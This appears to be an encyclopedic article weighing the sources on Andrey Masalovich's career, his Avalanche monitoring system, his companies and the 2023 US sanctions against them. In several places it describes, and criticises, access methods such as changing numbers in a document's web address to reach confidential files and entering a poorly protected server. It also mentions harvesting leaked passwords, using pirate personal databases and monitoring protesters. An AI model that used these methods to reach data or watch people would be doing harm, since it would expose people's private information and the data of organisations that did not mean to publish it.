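# Andrey Masalovich: career of a Russian internet-intelligence specialist

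## Education, early technology work and state service

Andrey Igorevich Masalovich (Андрей Масалович), born in Novosibirsk in 1961, is a Russian programmer, businessman and lecturer who specialises in finding information on the internet. He developed a search and monitoring system called Avalanche, heads the Inforus group of companies, and has a following in Russia as a commentator on cybersecurity. According to biographies, he earlier worked as a mathematician, founded a games company, designed supercomputers and served as an officer of a state agency for secure communications.

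Masalovich's earlier life is hard to check. Most accounts repeat all or part of one profile, which seems to come from Masalovich himself or from the people who host his talks. A full copy appears on a blog beneath his paper *Competitive intelligence and military-technical cooperation*, written around 2010. The profile mentions interviews from 2020, so it is later than the paper. It has no named author and no references, one of its figures is almost certainly wrong, and its two statements about his military rank contradict each other. Conference biographies and photo captions give shorter versions of the same story, but their agreement is weak evidence because one person may have supplied them all.

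### Open sources and competitive intelligence

Masalovich's field is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which involves finding and analysing information from public sources such as websites, registries and social media. Police, journalists, soldiers and companies all use it. In competitive intelligence, a company uses these methods to study its rivals, partners and possible threats so that it can make better decisions. In his conference slides, *Быстрее, глубже, точнее* ("Faster, deeper, more precise"), Masalovich defines competitive intelligence as work done within the law and ethical norms, and contrasts it with industrial espionage. His rules for practitioners are to avoid expensive or laborious methods, break no law or ethical norm, and leave no traces. He cites as its legal basis Article 29 of the Russian constitution, which gives everyone the right to seek and pass on information by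 any lawful means.

Masalovich's own examples come close to the limits of law and ethics. In the paper, he starts from a harmless document on a large IT company's server, at a web address ending in 98. He changes the number to 97, then to 96, and finds an internal comparison of the company's products with those of its competitors, marked highly confidential. He breaks no password, but the company plainly did not mean outsiders to read the file. His narrow defence is that the analyst does not "directly" violate the laws and ethical norms of his own country, which leaves open whether the analyst breaks the law of the country where the server is located.

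In a second case, which the journalist Olga Popova recorded from his account, Russian-made helicopters shot down in Georgia contained new Russian parts that Russia had not sold there. Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, wanted to know where the parts came from. Masalovich reasoned that only one plant, in the Urals, repaired the gearboxes for these helicopters, and that each gearbox travelled with its own form. He found forms for parts sent on to Ukraine. Guessing that a dealer in stolen parts would not advertise them but might boast of selling Israeli drones, he searched for drones and found a five-person firm in Odessa. Up to that point, he was reasoning from information anyone could look up. Then, in his words, "I climb into their server", which he describes as full of holes. There he found a form offering a gearbox for $220,000. It is hard to see how entering the server fits the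 definition in his slides.

### Studies and degree

Masalovich was born in Novosibirsk, according to the profile and OpenSanctions, a database that combines sanctions lists with company registers. After school he studied at the faculty of applied mathematics of the Moscow Aviation Institute, which trained Soviet aerospace engineers. In 1989 he defended a dissertation for the degree of candidate of physical and mathematical sciences.

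Candidate of sciences is the lower of the two research degrees in the Soviet and Russian system. A researcher earns it by writing a dissertation and defending it before a council of scholars. The higher degree, doctor of sciences, tends to come much later, if at all. Vladimir Levin, a leading computer designer, became a candidate in 1955 and a doctor in 1974, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's biography *Vladimir Konstantinovich Levin*. HSE University in Moscow translates the candidate's degree as "PhD", so a RIA Mediabank photo caption from a symposium uses an accepted equivalent when it introduces Masalovich as "Ph.D. (physics and mathematics)".

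The degree is plausible, and nothing contradicts it. The biographies leave out the dissertation's title, the supervisor and the awarding institution, any of which would let a reader look for it in a library catalogue. They also leave out his research topic, which might show whether his later work on neural networks and parallel computers grew out of that research.

Two sources describe another academic distinction differently. A short author's note beneath the 2010 paper lists a 1993 scholarship for "Outstanding Scientists of Russia" from the "RAI", probably a slip for RAN, the Russian initials of the Academy of Sciences. DefCamp's *Andrei Masalovich*, a speaker biography from a Romanian security conference, calls him a "Distinguished Scholar awarded by the Russian Academy of Sciences", which sounds like a title of honour rather than a grant to a working scientist. The note is the better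 source to rely on because it is more specific and gives a year.

According to the profile, he also completed a specialised programme in London in 1992, followed by similar courses in the United States and Canada. The profile does not name the schools or give the subjects or length of the courses.

### Games, neural networks and a supercomputer

Eagle Dynamics, which makes combat flight simulators, is the best known of these companies. The American company Strategic Simulations published its first simulator, *Su-27 Flanker*, in 1995. Players flew a Russian fighter over Crimea and could build new missions with an editor. According to the profile, Masalovich founded Eagle Dynamics, his first company, with Nick Grey and Igor Tishin.

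The usual account is that Grey and Tishin founded the company in Moscow in 1991 and that Grey also directed the first game. A company description at Game Chronicles, *Company Information*, confirms the year and the city but names no founders. The claim that Masalovich founded the company, with Grey and Tishin as his associates, rests on the profile alone, which does not describe what he did there or when he left. *Company Information* mentions a staff of 55, most of them graduates of Moscow universities. An applied mathematician from an aviation institute would have fitted in well there, and Masalovich plausibly had some part in the company's beginnings, as an early partner, investor or programmer.

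By 1995, according to the same account, he had moved on to neural networks and opened a firm called Tora-Center to develop and promote them. A neural network is a program that learns to recognise patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. The profile gives the firm's first-year turnover as more than one billion dollars but lists no products or customers.

That figure is not credible. A start-up that made that much selling neural networks in Russia in 1995 would have become one of the country's larger businesses within months, and there would be far more record of it than one sentence in a biography. The amount may have been in rubles rather than dollars. Before the 1998 redenomination, a billion rubles was worth a little over $200,000, which is a believable first year for a small software company. This is a guess, but it is more plausible than the dollar figure.

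OpenSanctions lists Masalovich as general director of a limited company called Gruppa Tora ("Tora Group"), in a record drawn in part from Russian company registers. The entry has no dates and no description of the business, so Gruppa Tora could be a successor to Tora-Center, a sister company, or a later venture that reused the name. The record makes it more likely that Masalovich did use "Tora" as a business name.

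According to the profile, Masalovich worked at the Kvant research institute in Moscow, was chief designer of the MVS-100 and supervised its architecture and software. The MVS-100 was a multiprocessor computer, which split a large calculation among many processors that worked at the same time and exchanged intermediate results. Its basic components were Intel i860 microprocessors and transputers, which are chips with built-in links for connecting them to one another. The claim about Masalovich's role is easier to test, because historians of Soviet computing have written about the machine.

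The Russian Virtual Computer Museum biography credits the design of the MVS-100 to Levin, who made the machine between 1993 and 1995. Levin had run Kvant and its forerunner since 1976 and went on to design the successor, the MVS-1000. The biography does not mention Masalovich. *MPI-MVS-100 Programming System Technology of Source Text Programs Processing* (Abramova, Vershubskii and colleagues, 1999), a technical guide to programming the machine, has five authors, and Masalovich is not one of them. The guide covers a version of MPI, a standard way for processors to exchange messages, adapted to the MVS-100. It explains how to translate a program, link it to the necessary libraries and configure it to run across the machine.

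The absence of Masalovich's name from the Levin biography and the software guide is only weak evidence that he did not work on the project. A biography of Levin has no reason to list his staff, and the guide covers one software package from several years after the design was finished. However, Levin is credited as chief designer, which leaves little room for a second. Soviet and Russian computer projects also had deputy chief designers, as Levin himself had been on earlier machines. Masalovich may have led some part of the MVS-100, perhaps in software, and later accounts may have inflated his title. It is reasonable to conclude that he worked on the MVS-100 at Kvant, though no outside source confirms it, but the evidence probably does not support calling him its chief designer.

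In 1998, according to the profile, he received a US patent on algorithms for process control, the automatic regulation of industrial equipment. US patents are numbered and public, so this claim should be easy to verify, but the profile gives neither the patent's number nor its title. At about the same time, he became an expert for INTAS, a Brussels-based association that funded joint research with scientists from the former Soviet Union. The profile does not specify which projects he assessed or for how long.

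### FAPSI, the KGB and the question of rank

FAPSI, the Federal Agency for Government Communications and Information, was formed on 24 December 1991, in the last days of the Soviet Union. It inherited two branches of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The 8th Main Directorate handled ciphers and protected government communications, and the 16th Directorate intercepted the communications of others. The size of FAPSI's staff was secret. Russia dissolved FAPSI in March 2003 and divided its functions among other agencies. According to Hosaka's *Putin's Counterintelligence State* (2022), a critical part went to the FSB, the main domestic successor to the KGB.

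Masalovich is usually described as a retired lieutenant colonel of FAPSI. The description appears in the author's note beneath the 2010 paper and in his DefCamp biography. James Reddick repeats it without giving a source in *Treasury Department hits Russian disinformation operators with sanctions*, a 2023 news report in The Record on American sanctions that covered Masalovich. Alexei Repin, who interviewed him for the Russian state broadcaster RT, calls him a retired lieutenant colonel of the "special services" in *«Информация сразу попадает к противнику»* ("The information goes straight to the enemy", 2026), without naming an agency.

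The description of Masalovich as a "KGB colonel" comes from the longer profile, which says he then joined FAPSI and retired as a lieutenant colonel. It later calls him "the former KGB colonel" once more. Taken literally, this means he lost a rank, since a colonel is one step above a lieutenant colonel. It also means he became a colonel by the age of 30, because the KGB ended in 1991, and within about two years of defending a dissertation in mathematics. Such a career would be extraordinary, and his own author's note describes no such career.

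A FAPSI lieutenant colonel could come to be described as a KGB colonel without anyone intending to deceive. Anyone who served in the 8th or 16th Directorate before December 1991 was a KGB officer and could have moved into FAPSI without changing jobs. People also commonly shorten "lieutenant colonel" to "colonel" in speech. Whether Masalovich began in the KGB is unknown. The only evidence that he did is the profile, which is least reliable on this point.

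The lower rank is more likely true than not. The texts that mention it probably all draw on Masalovich himself, and none provides a service record or a former colleague's confirmation. But he has used the description for some fifteen years when addressing people who work in Russian security, and claiming a false FAPSI rank to them would be risky. He was also about 42 when the agency closed, an unremarkable age for a lieutenant colonel.

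These accounts omit his dates of service, unit and duties. A lieutenant colonel of FAPSI might have broken ciphers, written software, guarded telephone exchanges or managed a budget. Nothing in the biographies supports the idea that Masalovich learned internet intelligence in the service, though his later customers may well assume he did.

Any service in FAPSI must have fallen between December 1991 and March 2003, when the agency existed. The profile lists private and civilian work in the same years: the London course in 1992, the early years of Eagle Dynamics, the MVS-100 in the middle of the decade, Tora-Center from 1995, the patent in 1998 and the founding of Inforus in 2001. The two therefore probably overlapped, unless he served only briefly or the profile misdates the companies. His work at Kvant may explain part of the overlap. The institute grew out of a design bureau that built special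 computers for defence, and an officer with a mathematics degree could have held his commission while working there. In that case, his work on the supercomputer would have been part of his military service. No source makes that connection, and it would not account for Eagle Dynamics or Tora-Center. Even in 1990s Moscow, it would have been unusual for a serving signals-intelligence officer to run a neural-network business and take courses in the West. Retirement before 1995 would resolve most of the conflict, but he would then have reached lieutenant colonel by about 34.

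## The Inforus companies, the Avalanche system and the US sanctions

By the early 2000s, Masalovich was building the business he still runs. According to the profile, he founded Inforus, a consortium of about a hundred Russian IT companies, in 2001, and a year later began working on information security and business intelligence, often for the Russian government. The profile also mentions contracts in 2004 to develop Linux software for the government of Taiwan, and a post from 2005 as head of information technology at Business Russia, an association of private companies. His main product, the Avalanche monitoring system, dates from roughly the same period. In slides for a 2014 conference, *Кибервойна, день первый* ("Cyberwar, day one"), he describes the technology as more than ten years old.

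### Inforus, Avalanch and Lavina Puls

Masalovich heads five organisations that OpenSanctions lists separately. Three are called Inforus, and two are named after his product. Biographies and news reports tend to call him the head of "Inforus" as if it were a single organisation.

| Organisation | Legal form | Masalovich's role | Registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium Inforus | Non-commercial partnership | President | 2001, according to the profile |
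| AO Inforus | Joint-stock company | General director | Probably 2012 |
| ZAO Inforus | Closed joint-stock company | General director | Unknown |
| AO Avalanch | Joint-stock company | General director | Probably 2011 |
| Lavina Puls | Limited company | General director, with a 30.78% share | Unknown |

The consortium is a membership body made up of separate companies. The presidency did not make Masalovich their owner or manager, so the figure of a hundred firms is little indication of the size of his own business. The profile is also the only source for that figure.

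OpenSanctions describes AO Inforus as an active IT services company. This company, not the consortium, is on the US sanctions list. ZAO Inforus may be an earlier company or the same one under an old name, since Russia abolished the closed joint-stock company (ZAO) as a legal form in 2014.

The two probable dates in the table are inferred from the companies' Russian state registration numbers, which include the last two digits of the year of the register entry. OpenSanctions leaves the date fields blank. The inferred dates would make AO Avalanch a year older than AO Inforus, and both about ten years younger than the consortium. AO Avalanch probably no longer exists in its original form, because OpenSanctions names a limited company called Avalanch as its successor.

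"Lavina" is Russian for "avalanche", and Lavina Puls is the name of both a company and a service. In the 2014 slides, Avalanche is the underlying technology and Lavina Puls is a version that customers use online. Masalovich runs the company but owns less than a third of it.

Inforus is also easy to confuse with InfoRos, a Russian news agency. On 3 March 2022, the U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on nine InfoRos employees in *Treasury Sanctions Russians Bankrolling Putin and Russia-Backed Influence Actors* (2022). The Treasury said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, ran the agency and its network of more than 1,000 websites, as CyberScoop's *Treasury Department sanctions alleged Russian cyber-espionage, disinformation sources* reports. Masalovich has no known connection with InfoRos. The Treasury later accused Inforus, too, of helping the GRU, which makes the confusion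 understandable.

### How Avalanche works

Avalanche continuously monitors subjects that the customer chooses in advance, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of pages for each query. In his 2019 slides, *Система контроля оперативной обстановки в цифровом пространстве* ("A system for controlling the operational situation in the digital space"), Masalovich describes a separate "matrix of interests and threats" for each department of a client organisation. Staff can add sources, headings and topics as their concerns change.

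One of his examples is the 2015 world swimming championships in Kazan, where the headings included rallies, ethnic and religious tension, crime and radical Islam, but also the opposition and criticism of the championships and the police. A system with these settings would help the authorities find people planning violence, but it would also monitor people who were only complaining.

Once the customer has chosen the topics, search robots collect the material. These programs visit web pages, copy what they find and follow the links to further pages. According to both sets of slides, Avalanche has more than 20 types of robot, covering news sites, more than 20 social networks and what Masalovich calls the "grey" or "deep" internet. He more often calls this the invisible internet, meaning material that ordinary search engines do not show. For this material, the 2014 slides list "penetrating robots"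 that observe covertly.

The system then scores each item for importance and threat level. By 2019 Masalovich was describing the result as a set of "traffic lights" that show an official at a glance which topics need attention. The slides give no formula for the score and no rate of false alarms. The score probably depends partly on word lists, because one slide gives "Molotov cocktail", "incendiary mixture" and "flare" as signs of an early threat. Other slides show posts from 6 to 8 May that call for attacks on riot police, probably from the Moscow protests of 2012. Word lists catch posts like these well, but they also catch news reports, jokes and quotations, which somebody then has to read.

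The results go to a situation centre, a room or a set of screens from which officials follow events and give orders. The screens show heat maps of activity in a city or region, and the system alerts managers when something important happens. It also compiles dossiers on people and companies and draws graphs of the links between them. In 2019, Masalovich gave the example of a graph of the organisers of protests against Platon, a road toll for heavy lorries. For security, the system encrypts traffic, gives staff different access rights and logs what each employee does.

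Lavina Puls runs the same process in the cloud. The supplier operates the servers, and the customer receives only the results. Masalovich advertises this as a situation centre with "zero cost of ownership", which presumably refers to equipment, since the customer still pays for the service. He promises a working system in eight business days. According to his 2010 paper, an Avalanche installation took about six months to set up, although it began to produce results after the first test settings.

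The 2014 sales plan has four stages: "combat readiness" in a week, a situation centre in a month, a complete installation in three months and finally a "centre for active network confrontation". The slides do not describe what staff would do at this centre, but its name suggests that their work would go beyond monitoring.

Masalovich's main example of the need for an early-warning system is the unrest in Biryulyovo, a district in the south of Moscow, in October 2013. On 10 October a man stabbed a young local resident to death, and people in the district blamed migrants. Anger built over the next three days, partly in public on social networks, and on 13 October a crowd broke into a shopping centre and attacked a vegetable warehouse where many migrants worked. In the 2019 slides, Masalovich presents those days as an example of lost control. An early-warning system would have registered the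 rise in angry posts and the calls to gather, turned the district's light red, and alerted officials in time to send police or talk to residents.

The argument is reasonable, but Biryulyovo is evidence that the authorities failed rather than that Avalanche succeeded. The example was also chosen after the riot. Angry posts follow many killings, and most do not lead to a riot, so a fair test would count how often the system turned red and no riot followed. The police may also have had the information but lacked the will or the officers to act on it.

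Masalovich does claim some successes. On one slide from 2014, he credits Avalanche with showing the outcome of talks between extremists and the leadership of Chechnya before the media reported it. Another slide shows a robot entering a closed section of an arms traders' portal, where a Ukrainian firm was preparing to sell parts for Russian combat helicopters. This looks very much like the case Popova recorded, but in her version Masalovich worked out where to look and got into the server himself. Perhaps the robot did part of the work, or perhaps he later credited his product with his own detective work.

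### Exposed files and lawful methods

Masalovich begins his explanation of how Avalanche reaches hidden material by noting that many of an organisation's documents are neither public nor protected, a point most security specialists would accept. Employees leave folders open, use a file server as if it were a personal memory stick, or put a draft in temporary storage and forget it. Faulty page code can hide a document from search engines but leave it open to visitors. The owner believes such a file is private because nobody has found it, but a robot that repeatedly checks a large number of places will sometimes find it.

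In the 2010 paper he claims to have seen more than 50,000 open folders on the Pentagon's servers. He also describes a military conference in the United States where most of the talks were secret. The organisers protected the conference server well, so he looked for drafts of the main speech in less secure storage elsewhere. He writes that within ten minutes he had the last draft, which was 27 pages long, had no secrecy marking and matched the text of the classified version. This part of the story is difficult to believe, because he could hardly have known that the texts matched without also seeing the classified version.

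Masalovich writes in the paper that the robots "operate only by legal methods" and use no password-cracking tools or Trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as harmless ones. This seems at odds with his statement just before it that in most cases the robots manage to open folders on servers and get to hidden and even confidential information. He also reports that in December 2009 they collected more than 5,000 pairs of logins and passwords that had become public through security errors.

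Both statements can be true if "legal" means only that the robot breaks nothing to get in. The law usually covers more than that. Article 272 of the Russian criminal code punishes unlawful access to protected computer information when the intruder copies it, even if no password was cracked. Lawyers can argue about whether an open folder counts as protected, particularly if the documents inside are marked confidential. Masalovich's list of routes also includes flaws that let a visitor get around the protection of a closed section. He distinguishes this from hacking, but a prosecutor might not.

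So his assurance about the tools the robots use does not settle whether a particular search was lawful. That would depend on the country, the file and what the customer did with it, and no court is known to have examined Avalanche. The paper was also partly a sales pitch. It dealt with threats to Russian arms exports and recommended, among other things, a monitoring system built on Avalanche. A state customer with its own legal powers would probably have worried less about legality than a private company.

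### Who bought it

The state has been the main customer. The fullest account of the buyers is a magazine article that the same blog reproduces below the profile. The blog does not name the magazine, but it is probably Forbes Russia, because a 2018 slide by Masalovich cites that magazine's second issue of 2015 for an account of Avalanche.

According to the article, his largest customers at various times were the defence ministry, the interior ministry, the FSB and the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. State bodies and the security services accounted for two-thirds of the revenue from Avalanche installations. During the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the system helped to prepare reports for the interior ministry's leadership on online threats, including provocations and compromising material. Masalovich's slides from that year include one on the situation in Sochi, which is consistent with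 this account.

The article quotes an employee of Kribrum, a Russian company that also monitors social media, who calls Avalanche a niche product made for exactly these customers. A competitor has no reason to exaggerate Masalovich's standing with the security services, though the employee might have wanted to suggest that Avalanche was unsuitable for anyone else. The list of customers and the revenue share are less reliable because both may come from Masalovich, and naming the FSB as a client is good advertising in his business. The list is still believable, since his slides are clearly aimed at officials and police. The article gives no contract values, so the FSB could have bought a large system or a short trial.

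The article's main private case involves Gazprombank, one of Russia's largest banks. In 2012 a bank employee was at the centre of a public scandal over a road accident, and he sued a blogger, a boy's parents and the newspaper *Kommersant*. According to Masalovich, the bank's lawyers and publicists turned the whole internet against them, and the anger spread from the man to the bank. Masalovich took on the problem, and during the trial many of the hostile mentions of the bank became less prominent. "The Internet just turned off", he told the magazine. He explained that Avalanche finds the sources of negative material and that the next step is "information confrontation".

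He does not describe that next step, and Gazprombank did not answer the magazine's questions. Public anger often fades on its own, so the case is poor evidence that he calmed it. But the case does show that by about 2015 he was offering to influence online opinion as well as measure it.

### The sanctions of February 2023

The United States sanctioned Masalovich, AO Inforus and Lavina Puls on 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They were among the 22 people and 83 organisations in the U.S. Treasury's *Targeting Key Sectors, Evasion Efforts, and Military Supplies* (2023). The Treasury accused the two companies of giving technical support to the GRU's "malign influence operations", including the management of false social media personas, which are invented people whose accounts spread messages while hiding who runs them. It also accused Masalovich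 of working to sell abroad the "internet monitoring and influence technology he designed for the GRU".

The Treasury sanctioned all three under Executive Order 14024, which President Biden signed in April 2021. The order allows sanctions on people and companies that operate in certain sectors of the Russian economy, including technology. The Treasury therefore had to establish only that the three worked in Russian technology, which Masalovich has advertised for decades. The accusations about the GRU explain why the Treasury chose them, but the sanctions do not legally depend on those accusations being true.

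In the same announcement, the Treasury sanctioned a Swiss-Italian businessman for acting on behalf of the Russian government, after accusing him of buying Western equipment for Russia's intelligence services and military. That ground was also available for Masalovich, but the Treasury made no such formal finding about him. Its evidence may have been weaker, or it may have preferred the ground that was easiest to defend. The announcement gave no documents, dates, account names or examples of operations in his case.

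The GRU is part of the defence ministry, which the magazine article lists among the largest buyers of Avalanche, so the GRU quite likely used the system or at least had access to it. The accusation that Masalovich designed it for the GRU fits less well with his own account, in which the technology is older than 2004 and also went to banks and civilian ministries, though he could have built a special version.

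The claim about false personas has the least outside support. Masalovich's 2018 slides show that he knew the subject. They cover choosing a target audience, planting content and "managing the perception of reality", and they define psychological operations as the manipulation of opinion. But people who defend against such campaigns teach the same material, and he attributes some of his definitions to a Pentagon manual. Outsiders had better evidence about 0Day Technologies, another Russian company on the same sanctions list. Hackers leaked its files in 2020, and The Record describes a control panel in them for creating fake accounts. No comparable leak is known for Inforus or Lavina Puls, so this accusation rests on the Treasury's word. The Treasury may well have good intelligence that it cannot publish, but readers cannot check it.

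Later reports made the accusations sound stronger. Cimpanu (2023), in *US Treasury sanctions Russian cyber and influence firms*, wrote that the two companies "ran" influence operations for the GRU, whereas the Treasury had accused them of providing technical support. He also wrote that Masalovich sold the technology to other countries, but the Treasury had said only that he tried to. These reports draw on the same Treasury announcement, so they are not additional evidence. According to the Russian technology magazine Computerra, Masalovich himself warned at a business event in November 2026 that repeating a report many times does not independently confirm it.

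Intelligence Online, a trade publication about the intelligence business, is a second source on foreign sales. According to The Record, it reported that Masalovich had been offering Avalanche in Vietnam, Indonesia and Myanmar, and that Azerbaijan and Tajikistan already used it. None of these five governments is known to have confirmed a purchase. Cimpanu dates the reports on South East Asia to 2022 and 2023 and calls the product "election influence technology". The Record describes it as a tool for collecting and analysing data, which is closer to what Masalovich's slides show. His 2014 slides also include a system for following events in Kazakhstan that took seven days to set up, though this may have been a demonstration rather than a sale.

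The sanctions block any property the three have in the US and forbid Americans to do business with them. The Record points out that such measures are often largely symbolic, because companies close to the Russian state rarely do business in the US. The sanctions could matter more to a company looking for customers in Asia, because a foreign bank that handles dollars has good reason to refuse a payment to anybody on the American list, even when the buyer and seller are both outside the US.

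Ukraine has also sanctioned Masalovich and AO Inforus through its National Security and Defence Council. OpenSanctions records the Ukrainian listing without a date or reasons, so it is unclear whether Ukraine acted on its own information or followed the United States. In February 2026, OpenSanctions still listed Masalovich as sanctioned and barred from US government contracts. Neither country is known to have removed him since, and the listings probably still stood in December 2026.

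Masalovich has made no known public reply to the accusations, although he often speaks to Russian journalists and a denial would do him little harm at home. The listing may not embarrass him there, and some of his customers might even take it as a recommendation. Repin does not mention the listing when he introduces him to RT's readers in July 2026. The previous month, the state news service Vesti presented him as president of the Inforus consortium. Computerra used the same title on 30 November and added that he had developed Avalanche.

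## Courses, lectures and media commentary

Masalovich sells the Avalanche system and teaches the methods behind it, and each business promotes the other. In his 2010 paper on arms exports, he lists staff training first among four recommended measures, ahead of a leak audit, a monitoring system and a revised security policy. His 2014 slides on cyberwar mostly describe Avalanche and end with a list of courses.

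### What he teaches

The list has three courses at the Academy of Information Systems, a Russian training centre. The basic one, "Competitive intelligence on the internet", lasted two days. A three-day course combined competitive intelligence with information security. Another two-day course covered "information confrontation", the usual Russian term for hostile sides competing over what people read and believe.

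Masalovich's main audience was probably corporate security staff, perhaps alongside officials from the state bodies that bought Avalanche. The slides do not describe the students, but the work he covered in a 2018 master class is what corporate security departments do every day. He divides it into one-off checks and continuous monitoring. A check on a company or person looks for signs of fraud or bankruptcy, disputed property, and links to officials or criminals. Monitoring covers partners, staff, competitors and leaks of trade secrets.

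Masalovich says that internet intelligence has about 700 techniques and that the simplest and most powerful of them take two days to learn. He has published no list against which to check the number, which depends heavily on what counts as a separate technique. His basic course also lasts two days. The two-day estimate is still believable for the simplest methods, since anyone can learn in minutes to change a number in a web address. Learning to judge whether a document is genuine, or whether two records concern the same person, must take much longer.

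He argues that companies need the training because almost none of them protect their information. He cites a 2006 study by InfoWatch, a Russian data-protection company, which found that only 2 percent did. He says that in three years of auditing firms and special services, he found leaks every time. InfoWatch sells protection against leaks and Masalovich sells audits, so both had a reason to stress the problem. Companies that pay for an audit may also be the ones that already suspect a leak.

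### From documents to people

Masalovich has spoken several times at RusCrypto, a Russian conference on cryptography and information security, and his slides show how his subject widened. His 2010 paper was mainly about finding documents, such as a draft speech or an internal product comparison. His 2014 talk, "Cyberwar, day one", focused more on groups of people. He showed dossiers on the leaders of extremist groups, a graph of one target's connections, a rise in online activity before an election, and an analysis of "information attacks". He also advertised WebBez, a set of 18 scanners that look for security flaws in websites and run 2,000 tests in ten minutes.

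The 2018 master class begins with the older subject, and Masalovich goes through company databases, tax and court records, and specialised search engines. He then lists "pirate databases", which presumably contain leaked or stolen personal records, a few slides after telling his audience that competitive intelligence breaks no law. Russian law restricts the use of personal data without consent, so a student would have found it hard to use such databases legally.

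The second half of the class is about social networks. Masalovich shows how an opinion leader's activity looks on a graph, and how an hourglass shape can indicate a botnet, a group of automated accounts under common control. He compares the natural spread of a news story with a deliberate campaign. In other slides, he promises a quick analysis of an audience's mental health and presents a "poisoned drop" method for influencing chosen people.

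Masalovich's main example is the American elections. According to one slide, 68 Facebook likes are enough to determine a person's skin colour with 95 percent probability and homosexuality with 88 percent. The percentages match those in a well-known 2013 study by the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues, but they mean less than the slide suggests. In the study, 88 percent meant that when the program compared one gay man with one straight man, it told them apart 88 times in 100. Picking out gay men from the whole population is much harder, because they are a small minority and false alarms outnumber correct guesses. Masalovich also goes beyond the study's evidence when he uses these figures to describe a campaign in which better psychological profiles lead to better targeting and then to "action". The study measured how well likes predict traits, not whether anyone could use them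 to change a vote.

*Остаться невидимкой* ("Staying invisible"), from 2019, is about the traces people leave online and how investigators use them. One case is Bachosens, malicious software whose author used advanced encryption but left his source code on a public site and a name in the program. Researchers followed these mistakes to a man in Tiraspol, Moldova. Another is Strava, a fitness app whose map of users' runs revealed the locations of American military bases. Masalovich also covers stylometry, which compares writing habits to work out who wrote an anonymous text.

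Some of Masalovich's advice would suit an ordinary person who wants privacy, but some of it would help a person under investigation. He explains "leave no traces", one of his rules for competitive intelligence, with a list that includes a false trail, a cover story and "insufficient evidence". An analyst who only reads public records should have little need to worry about evidence. He also uses the case of Guccifer 2.0, the online persona that released files stolen from the US Democratic Party in 2016. American investigators identified the GRU officer behind it through an exposed network address, and Masalovich concludes that one should always hide the address.

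Masalovich ends the same talk by proposing express courses for managers, specialists and ordinary users, arguing that a person can learn the basics of security in one day. He cites China, which he says was opening five training centres for 10,000 specialists each, and Singapore, which estimated that it needed 15,000. A one-day course could teach people to use better passwords and spot a false email, but it would not train such specialists, and he calls it only a first step.

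His emphasis shifted from documents to influence campaigns between 2010 and 2018, following public interest, especially after the American election of 2016. The shift was not a clear break, because he was already offering the course on information confrontation in 2014, and a conference talk covers whatever suits that year's programme.

### The helicopter parts

The story of the Russian helicopter parts in Georgia best shows how Masalovich reasons. It did not make it into Popova's Forbes Russia article on competitive intelligence, but she tells it in another text. In her account, he begins with the countries that could have supplied the parts. The Czech Republic was one suspect, but it had already sold everything it had. That left Ukraine, which had been selling weapons to Georgia. The suspicion was reasonable, but it was not evidence and did not explain where Ukraine got newly repaired Russian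 parts.

So he asked specialists which helicopter parts break. They told him that helicopters in combat often need new parts, and that heavy machine guns most often damage the rear and the gearbox. He then focused on the gearbox, and the repair forms from the Urals plant led him to Ukraine.

To trace the seller, Masalovich worked out a likely profile. He reasoned that a dealer in such parts would avoid the state arms exporter and use a small, new firm with an export licence that officially sold something like tinned tomatoes. Its head would be a serving or former intelligence officer. He based his search for Israeli drones, which intermediaries could sell legally, on this profile. He found a firm in Odessa that had received its export licence at once. Its head had graduated from a military command school 15 years earlier and then spent ten years in Germany.

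According to Masalovich, the form he found on the firm's poorly protected server led to a helicopter that was officially flying over Crimea but was actually being taken to a warehouse in Odessa. He says he spent a week not knowing how to start, then about a day working, half an hour of it productively.

The early steps are good detective work because each answer greatly narrows the search. The profile of the seller is weaker, since many small exporters in Ukraine must have been run by former officers, and Masalovich describes the guess that worked but not any that failed. The last step is also incomplete, because a form offering a gearbox for sale shows that the firm traded in such parts, not that it supplied the helicopters shot down in Georgia. To show that, he would have needed a serial number from the wreckage.

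No independent confirmation of the story is known. Masalovich supplied the form that accompanies Popova's text and explained that it was only a sample. The decisive evidence came from the server, and entering it goes beyond using open sources. Without that step, he would have had a suspicious firm but would not have found the gearbox. Masalovich sells a search system, but a competitive-intelligence specialist who published the text with his permission concluded that technical tools matter far less than analysis.

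### KiberDed

For most of his career, Masalovich spoke mainly to other specialists. His profile lists more than 200 publications and dozens of courses. Forbes Russia introduced him to business readers in 2015, and the profile says he gave several long interviews about competitive intelligence in 2020. He has since built a wider audience through his own video and Telegram channels as "КиберДед" (KiberDed, "Cyber Grandpa"). Repin confirms the nickname in his interview for RT.

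In 2024, Masalovich appeared before a more official audience at the "Inventing the Future" symposium. A RIA Mediabank photograph shows him in a cybersecurity session beside Yegor Bogomolov, a "white hacker", or someone who tests systems with their owners' permission. The caption calls Masalovich the founder of "the Modern School of Internet Intelligence in Russia", which could refer to an actual school or just be praise.

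Dated statements by Masalovich from 2025 are hard to find. His 2026 commentary is much better documented and covers phone fraud, messaging apps, the conflict with the West and artificial intelligence.

### Fraud and messengers

Phone fraud is a natural subject for a Russian commentator. Kolomychenko (2026) writes for Carnegie Politika that it was so widespread by the end of 2025 that President Putin was publicly claiming victory over it, with losses down by 33 percent. She is plainly sceptical of the claim.

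In July 2026 Masalovich told Repin that every fraud has two steps: the caller gets the victim's attention, then draws the victim in. He said the second step changes every week. That summer, for example, callers posed as university staff and asked applicants for their details. Because the first step never changes, he advises people to treat every unknown caller as an enemy. One of his acquaintances has set a barking dog as the ringtone for unknown numbers. Masalovich also advises people to agree on a code question or gesture with relatives and colleagues.

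The code question is good advice, particularly now that software can imitate a relative's voice. His claim that the whole country could end fraud "in one minute" by eliminating the first step is only trivially true. People cannot ignore every call from an unknown number, because clinics, schools and couriers also call from them. He also says, without giving figures, that the main targets are soldiers, civil servants and senior managers, rather than children or pensioners as most people think.

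His technical explanations are less reliable. He says that a chat is no longer private if one person uses a phone and the other a computer, because the server then decrypts the messages and encrypts them again. This is not true of messengers in general. Signal, for instance, encrypts messages from end to end on computers too, so its server cannot read them. He also calls this re-encryption a "zero-day" vulnerability, but that term means a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has fixed it, not a deliberate choice about where to encrypt.

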